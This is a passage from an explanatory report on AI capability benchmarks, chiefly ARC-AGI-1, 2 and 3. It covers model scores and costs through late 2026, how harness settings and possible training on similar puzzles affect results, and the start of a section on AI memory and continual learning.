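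Results on less structured tasks are more mixed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models were better value than people only on small budgets, up to $3,300 at most. Much of the human effort had gone into ideas that failed, so this work requires choosing what to try next as well as carrying out a plan.

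Studies of actual use also suggest that the horizon overstates what models can do at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI completes far shorter tasks than the METR trend predicts. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks at OpenAI also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections based on that trend. These data may partly reflect which tasks employees choose to give to AI. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a more direct test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its overall index of AI capabilities.

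## Can models infer a new rule from a few examples?

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, the solver must work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples, whereas a planning problem states exactly what each action does. Language models failed almost all of these puzzles until late 2024, which made ARC-AGI a standard example of a test that bigger models could not pass. The leading models of November 2026 solve nearly all of them. How much this shows about their ability to learn depends on how much they had practised on similar puzzles.

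### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 alongside a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training or by building in knowledge of the task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, restate the alternative. They define a general intelligence as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that its developers neither designed nor trained it for. Roughly,

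efficiency = skill on new tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems each solve 90% of a set of puzzles, but one practised on 400 similar puzzles and the other on a million. They have the same skill, but the first learned it far more efficiently.

A test score measures only the top of that fraction, so Chollet designed the puzzles to limit the bottom. They require no language or facts about the world, only "core knowledge" that children typically have before age four, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and the difference between inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own logic, and the official test puzzles are secret, which limits how much past experience can help.

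### A small puzzle

Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, usually about three, and a test grid. Each grid is at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must apply that rule to the test grid and produce the whole result. It has two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong.

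One possible rule, according to the technology company Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure. An invented puzzle with that rule might contain these grids:

| Grid | Left shape | Right shape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Three blue cells in an L | One red cell | Only the blue L |
| Example 2 | One green cell | Four red cells in a square | Only the red square |
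| Example 3 | Three yellow cells in a column | Four blue cells in a row | Only the blue row |
| Test | Three green cells in a row | Four red cells in a square | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the blue shape, the left shape or the largest shape. The second example rules out the first two. Keeping the tallest shape also fits both examples, but the third rules it out because the tall column disappears and the flat row stays. Keeping the largest shape fits all three examples and gives the red square as the test answer. But keeping the widest shape also fits all three, and it gives the green row. A solver therefore needs some sense of which rules are natural, as well as a way to check them.

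Most puzzles in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, need only one or two steps, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). People take about 30 seconds on average. ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles take people about five minutes each. They often need several steps that build on one another, or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The designers also removed or changed puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of rules. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) listed as unsolved a puzzle in which a person might see spaceships with particles near the exhaust. The solver has to take the particles out of each ship and extend them from its nose.

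Human scores depend on who takes the test. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while online workers averaged 77% on a public set. For ARC-AGI-2, the usual human figure of 100% means at least two people solved each puzzle, but the average person scored 60%.

### Scores and costs from 2020 to 2026

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% that year and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called this an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models".

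Scores were low again on ARC-AGI-2. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 scored 6.5% and GPT-5 Pro 18.3% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. Scores recovered in about a year. The table combines figures from Willison, Vahdati and colleagues, Chollet and colleagues, and ARC Prize's *Results*, with the cost per puzzle in brackets where available.

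| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, high computing power | 87.5% ($4,500) | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% ($0.81) |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% ($2.20) |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% ($11.64) | 54.2% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% ($1.88) | 68.8% |
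| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes the top entries. Ten entries on the Foundation's list between June and November 2026 have the same score, 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models passed the average human tester in early 2026, but they still solve slightly less than a panel of people can together.

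The cost of scoring around 90% on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of about 390 between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Vahdati and colleagues caution that most of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel. The cost of each reasoning step therefore did not fall by the same factor.

Vahdati and colleagues also found that every kind of solver scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of a fundamental difficulty in combining rules. The best models no longer show such a large drop. GPT-6.2 scored less than three points lower on ARC-AGI-2. Smaller models still do much worse on the second version. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The drop was a weakness of particular systems, and larger reasoning models have mostly overcome it.

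### What changed after GPT-4o

Scaling up pretraining had little to do with the jump in 2024. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, six years after GPT-3. It argues that this is because such models can only retrieve patterns from their training data and interpolate between them. The paper gives no score for these models, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

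An experiment with GPT-4o complicates the explanation. Ryan Greenblatt had it write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists the result as 50%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o alone, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. If each program has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of n independent programs is right is

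1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct program, a thousand attempts will include at least one correct program 63% of the time. GPT-4o could evidently write the right rule for many puzzles it failed when answering directly, but it needed repeated attempts and a way to recognise a good one. Pretraining alone was therefore not enough, though it supplied much of what the search needed.

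Later solvers search more efficiently. In long reasoning, the model writes out its work before answering. It describes the examples, proposes a rule, applies it to each example, and tries again if the rule doesn't fit. Reinforcement learning makes this more reliable. Chollet and colleagues quote a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 flags that its solution might break one of the puzzle's constraints and plans to re-examine the arrangement of boxes.

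Models usually score higher when they reason more. With the same weights, Qwen3.8-27B scored 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low effort setting and 42.4% at a very high one, which cost $0.45 a puzzle. Extra reasoning can also be wasteful. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more deliberate Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Scores typically level off as thinking time grows, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

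A refinement loop moves some of this work into the harness. In the invented puzzle above, the model might first write a program that keeps the left shape. The harness runs the program on the three examples and, when it fails on the second, returns the error to the model. The model then tries keeping the tallest shape, which fails on the third example, and then the largest, which passes all three. Some harnesses keep many candidates at once and build new ones from the most successful. Jeremy Berman's version, which writes the rules in English instead of Python, raised Grok-4 from 16.0% to 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. A loop from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

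The examples make this possible by providing an exact test of every candidate, but they do not guarantee success, as the rule about the widest shape shows. Refinement also depends on describing the puzzle well. Das and colleagues had their system identify the objects in each grid, propose changes from a list of 22 basic patterns and keep the proposals that recurred across examples. Giving these proposals to a language model as hints raised its score from 15.0% to 20.5%, while having it answer several times without hints and vote on the result raised it only to 17.5%. Combining hints and voting raised it to 24.4%. Identifying the objects first therefore helped more than extra attempts alone, although the hints also required extra processing.

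Test-time training adjusts a trained network's weights for each puzzle. The solver makes a small training set from the puzzle's own examples. Three examples become 24 if it rotates and reflects them in all eight possible ways, and many more if it also swaps colours. Each altered version of the puzzle still has a consistent rule. The solver briefly trains the network on this set, then produces an answer for the test grid. This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set in the 2024 competition.

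### Small solvers built for the puzzles

Competitors in the Foundation's annual contest cannot use commercial models. Their programs must run without internet access on limited hardware, which in 2026 meant four mid-range NVIDIA processors for 12 hours (*ARCANA*, 2026). The 2025 winner, an NVIDIA team called NVARC, used a 4-billion-parameter language model and scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set at $0.20 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro, which could also write essays and transcribe speech, solved 31% of a different secret set at about four times the price.

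NVARC's low running cost leaves out much of the work behind its score. NVIDIA says the team moved the complex reasoning to an earlier stage, in which larger models generated practice puzzles. The small model trained on these and then used test-time training during the contest. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of generated examples. By Chollet's definition, all of that practice counts as experience, so although NVARC scored 24% at a running cost of only $0.20, it did not learn especially efficiently.

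The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is much smaller still, with 7 million parameters and no pretraining on text. It starts with a draft answer and a set of internal notes, updates the notes several times by comparing them with the puzzle and the draft, and then rewrites the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Reusing the same network gives the model many steps of computation. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

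CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It starts with random weights and searches for the most compact description of the puzzle, on the principle that a rule which explains the examples takes less space than a list of their cells. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Practice on similar puzzles cannot explain those successes, although its designers did choose a network structure that suits grids.

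| Solver | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model (2026) | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |
| NVARC (2025) | 4 billion | – | 24% |

The scores come from different test sets, so small differences in the table mean little. But the scores show that a solver can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without the broad knowledge of a large language model. Cognizant trained its model from scratch on ARC data and generated all its answers in just over four hours on one processor. None of these small solvers came close to the commercial models on ARC-AGI-2.

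That changed in the 2026 contest, when the winning entry, by Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. In January, Chollet and colleagues had judged that better engineering would be enough to reach high accuracy, but that matching human efficiency would take new scientific ideas. The winning score confirms the first part. It also shows that high accuracy no longer requires expensive computing at test time, but gives little indication of how much training the solver needed beforehand. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the contest's public ranking.

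### How much could practice explain?

When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it each grid as rows of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Since the digits themselves don't suggest colours, the model had almost certainly learned the pairings from ARC material in its training data.

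This does not show that the model had seen the test answers. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, and the Foundation publishes them for practice. OpenAI openly trained o3 on the public training set. Chollet and colleagues believe such familiarity helps models but could not measure how much.

A private test set prevents a model from memorising the exact puzzles, as long as the puzzles stay secret. The Foundation uses two secret sets of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles each. One is fully private and used only in the contest, where programs run offline. To test commercial models, the Foundation has to send the other set through the companies' servers, so it calls that set "semi-private" and accepts some risk of leaks.

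Even if the test puzzles stay perfectly secret, a developer can train a model on puzzles that closely resemble them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper outlines how this could work. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The improved model then repeats the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. If the public and private puzzles are of the same kind, the model may practise on so many puzzles similar to the private ones that it has little left to work out during the test.

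How well dense practice works depends on how many steps the puzzles need. Suppose there were 100 basic operations. They would form 10,000 two-step sequences, and a million practice puzzles could cover each one 100 times. They would also form 100 million four-step sequences, and the same million puzzles could cover at most 1% of them. To do well on long sequences, a model would have to recombine what it had practised. Dense practice is therefore a more plausible explanation for high scores on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2.

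The small solvers' results are consistent with this. Cognizant's model, trained only on ARC data, scored about 76% on the first version but only 17% on the second. The leading commercial models must have something more, but that could include far more practice on similar tasks as well as better reasoning. The 2026 contest doesn't settle the question either. Its test set was private, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the winning score of 91.25%, but the winning system could still have been trained on very similar tasks.

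The Foundation believes that developers have, deliberately or by accident, trained models on data that densely covers ARC-like puzzles. Its evidence shows that models have learned the format and that dense coverage is feasible, but not that any company generated puzzles on that scale, or how far scores would fall without them. A developer could measure that drop by training two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and comparing their scores on the private set.

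For the same reason, the scores are better evidence of skill than of efficiency in Chollet's sense. The cost per puzzle does not measure that efficiency either, because it covers only the computing power used during the test and not the model's earlier training. The Foundation now recommends that private puzzles differ in kind from any public examples. It did this with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026 despite scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

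## Can models learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it?

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come with worked examples. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player gets no examples, instructions or stated goal, and has to learn what the controls do and how to win by playing. The best models scored under 1% in March. In November, one model scored 100%, but it scored 70.3% when the harness kept less of its earlier reasoning.

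### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and, in some games, the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. In one game, the player has to turn a container the right way and then apply paint to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner, but nothing on the screen explains this. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

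The designers tried to limit how much past experience could help. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they draw only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and characters that pursue goals. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the designers also checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. A player pressing keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although introductory levels can be easier (1 in 355 in one game).

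The Foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and only games that at least two of them finished on first contact were eligible for the benchmark. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The benchmark has 25 public games and two secret sets of 55 each, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics. Official scores for commercial models come from the secret set called semi-private.

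### How actions become a score

A level's score depends on how many actions the model needed compared with a human baseline, roughly the median for people who finished that level:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 25, it scores (20/25)² = 64%. If it takes 40, it scores 25%. Because the ratio is squared, a model that relies on blind trial and error scores close to zero. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. To limit costs, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

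A game's score is a weighted average in which later levels count for more. In an invented game with five levels, a model finishes four.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

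The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 4.03/15, or 27%, despite finishing most of the game. A model that beats the human baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, but the extra credit cannot make up for levels it never finished.

When the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the official game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

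The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players, which is harder to match than the median used later. The change made little difference to the first models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% at launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% in the April version of the paper.

### How the early models failed

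ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the next two models. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18% in the Foundation's Standard harness, which kept the models' notes but not their private reasoning. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. The ordinary runs did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the researchers used a separate run that prompted the model to explain itself more.

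Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what the action was for. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth action, and by its sixth it had observed another key applying the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted actions testing ideas from Breakout. This resembles the earlier failures on ciphers and arithmetic, where models did better on familiar versions of a task than on equally logical unfamiliar ones.

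A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect, then went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

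### What the harness let models remember

Some of the trouble came from the official harness. OpenAI found that it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out much of the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold only about 42 pictures, too few for a level that takes 50 actions.

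OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between actions. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but not to general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that comparisons could be less equal if companies used different settings, and asked for the settings and costs to be reported clearly.

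The Foundation now reports results for two harnesses:

- The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write, and works the same way for every company's models.
- The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations, using features from the model's developer.

The table combines scores from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize's list of results, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal. The list does not include the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72%, but the model scored 81.2% on the Standard harness, so the higher score must have used the Provider Adapter.

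| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness can change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it slightly in the Provider Adapter. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

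### Thinking longer or remembering more

The Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table shows its scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each full run, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
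| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The model hardly needed extra effort when the harness preserved its reasoning. It scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, 34 points above its best Standard score. Effort mattered much more when the harness discarded the reasoning, probably because the model then had to reconstruct its understanding of the game before each action.

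In the Standard harness, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, when private reasoning was switched off. The Foundation does not explain the result, which could also be due to chance variation between runs.

Runs at higher effort levels generally cost less, because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns, and it has to process the conversation again on every turn. On the combinations of game and effort level solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

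The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played, since they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, a model must also decide what will matter later and write it down. A low Standard score may therefore mean that the model failed to learn the game, or that it learned something and then forgot it. The Foundation still considers the Standard result important because it expects a future general intelligence to cope with the Standard harness.

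### Fewer actions than people

In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who finished the level, so people who failed do not make the comparison easier for the model.

Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could win. The models' efficiency is evidence of efficient learning within a game, which ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 could not provide because their puzzles involve no exploration.

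The comparison has limits. People received a $5 bonus for each game they finished but nothing extra for using few actions, so they had little reason to spend a minute thinking to avoid a wasted key press. The model could reason at length before acting without lowering its score. The 99.9% run also cost about $340 per game, whereas the Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus the bonus. Action counts measure how much experience a player needed from the game, but not the computing power used or what the model learned in training.

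GPT-6 Astra's notes help explain its efficiency. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. In a game with mechanisms that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to describe a sequence of changes to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Other models have written similar notes, but GPT-6 Astra's were more precise and contained more information. Claude Opus 5 had already translated parts of games into algebra in July, including equations for reflections.

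The Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a separate harness that let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. People had no such tools, so these results reflect the model and its software together.

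Other developers had built harnesses of this kind before GPT-6 Astra appeared. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several from July 2026 that scored between 99% and 100% on the public games. One of them, Retrodict, scored 99.9% for $654. It records every picture and requires any proposed rule to reproduce the game's history before the model takes another action based on it. This addresses the problem of a model winning a level with a false theory, because a false theory will often conflict with something the model has already seen.

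These scores are less informative than the official ones because the public games are easier and developers can study them in advance. The Foundation showed this with a harness that gets a perfect score on the public games by replaying human moves. In another test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game. The models could evidently read the pictures and operate the controls, but a strategy that worked in one game did not necessarily help in another.

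### Better reasoning or practice at such games?

Preserving a model's reasoning raises its score but explains only part of the progress. It added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and 36 points for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the semi-private games. It cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness. That increase must have come from the model itself, whether from better reasoning, better notes or more relevant training.

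OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on many other tests, and the results give some evidence of a broader improvement. The score rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. It also rose from 5.5% to 39.0% on a test of exploiting software flaws that had become known in the previous three months, too recently for old training data to help much. The improvement was uneven, though. The score rose only from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE, a programming test, and from 60.9 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

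General skill at finding rules is not enough. GPT-5.6's skill at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles hardly carried over to the ARC-AGI-3 games in the Standard harness. Two other models on ARC Prize's list differ even more sharply on ARC-AGI-3 despite similar ARC-AGI-2 scores, although the list does not give the harness used for the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The games therefore require something that the static puzzles do not, such as choosing useful experiments or keeping track of results over many turns.

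Developers could have trained for these skills with similar games, because the benchmark's format became public before they finished training the models that did well. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, two months after the benchmark's launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how targeted training could use people to label useful actions, mistakes and recoveries in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning to reward exploration and self-correction. None of this is evidence that Anthropic did so.

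Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Witness, provides a partial check. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5's improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning noted that training on games of this type would produce this pattern.

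Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result might be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while doing far worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less. The smaller improvement is consistent with both explanations, and a model could have improved at reasoning in general and also practised on similar games.

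Even less information is available about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI states that the two harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement doesn't cover the training data. No leading developer appears to have published how much it trained its models on games like these, or how they would score without that training.

Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the games are secret. Dense practice is also harder than it was for the grid puzzles, because people designed each game by hand to differ from the others. But practice on unrelated games could still teach a useful routine, such as trying every key once, changing one thing at a time and checking whether a rule still holds on the next level. A model that learned this routine from imitation ARC games would have had targeted training, but the skill could still be useful elsewhere. Researchers would need to test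 the model in unseen environments with different displays, controls and kinds of goals to find out how far the skill carries over.

The annual contest shows what specialised preparation can achieve. In a 2025 preview contest, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions changed the picture. According to Faisal, the 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the Standard harness, but the contest used a different set of secret games and allowed purpose-built software.

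Many other models still do badly. In September, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.26%. In October, an updated version of the DeepSeek model scored 5.81%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored 2.82%. ARC Prize does not list which harness produced these scores, so some of the gap may be due to lost reasoning. Still, only a few companies' models had high scores in late 2026, and some new models did badly at the games even though the format had been public since March.

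### What closed games leave out

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one careful test can establish what a key does there. Outside such games, results often vary by chance. If one method works 80% of the time and another 60%, telling them apart reliably takes roughly 80 trials of each. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a model would run enough trials, or avoid drawing firm conclusions from the first few.

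Each game also has a fixed goal. Players aren't told what it is, but the game moves to the next level when they reach it. Someone improving a school or starting a research project may have to decide what counts as success, and may wait months to find out whether they achieved it. Players can also recover easily from mistakes, because they can restart a level and often undo a move. Nothing in a game changes while a model thinks, and the designers intended people to be able to finish any game in about 20 minutes. Models also don't need to carry what they learn in one game into the next.

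ARC Prize accepts that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and does not regard GPT-6 Astra as a general intelligence. The model scored lower on practical tests, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests professional work. These results show that near-perfect play in unfamiliar games is a poor guide to how often the same model will finish a practical task. They do not measure how much learning ability the model loses outside games, because the practical benchmarks have different scoring rules and often require specialist knowledge.

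## What can models remember, and can they learn on the job?

In most jobs, people become useful partly by remembering how the office works and which mistakes they made last month, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 can forget each game when it ends. Continual learning means making lasting improvements from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities. In the ten-ability profile of October 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. In tests from 2026, leading models improved with experience when a harness kept a record of it, but the improvement was uneven and the tests were short compared with a job.

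### Four places to keep a fact

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI assistant that one client wants invoices in euros. The assistant already knows what an invoice is, but the client's preference is new. An assistant can hold knowledge in four places.

| Place | What it might hold | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | What an invoice is | Until the developer releases a new version | Nothing about this client |
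| Context window | The conversation with the bookkeeper | Until the conversation ends or the harness cuts it | Limited room, and accuracy can fall as it fills |
| Stored notes | A line saying "this client: euros" | Until someone deletes it | The harness has to find the right note at the right moment |
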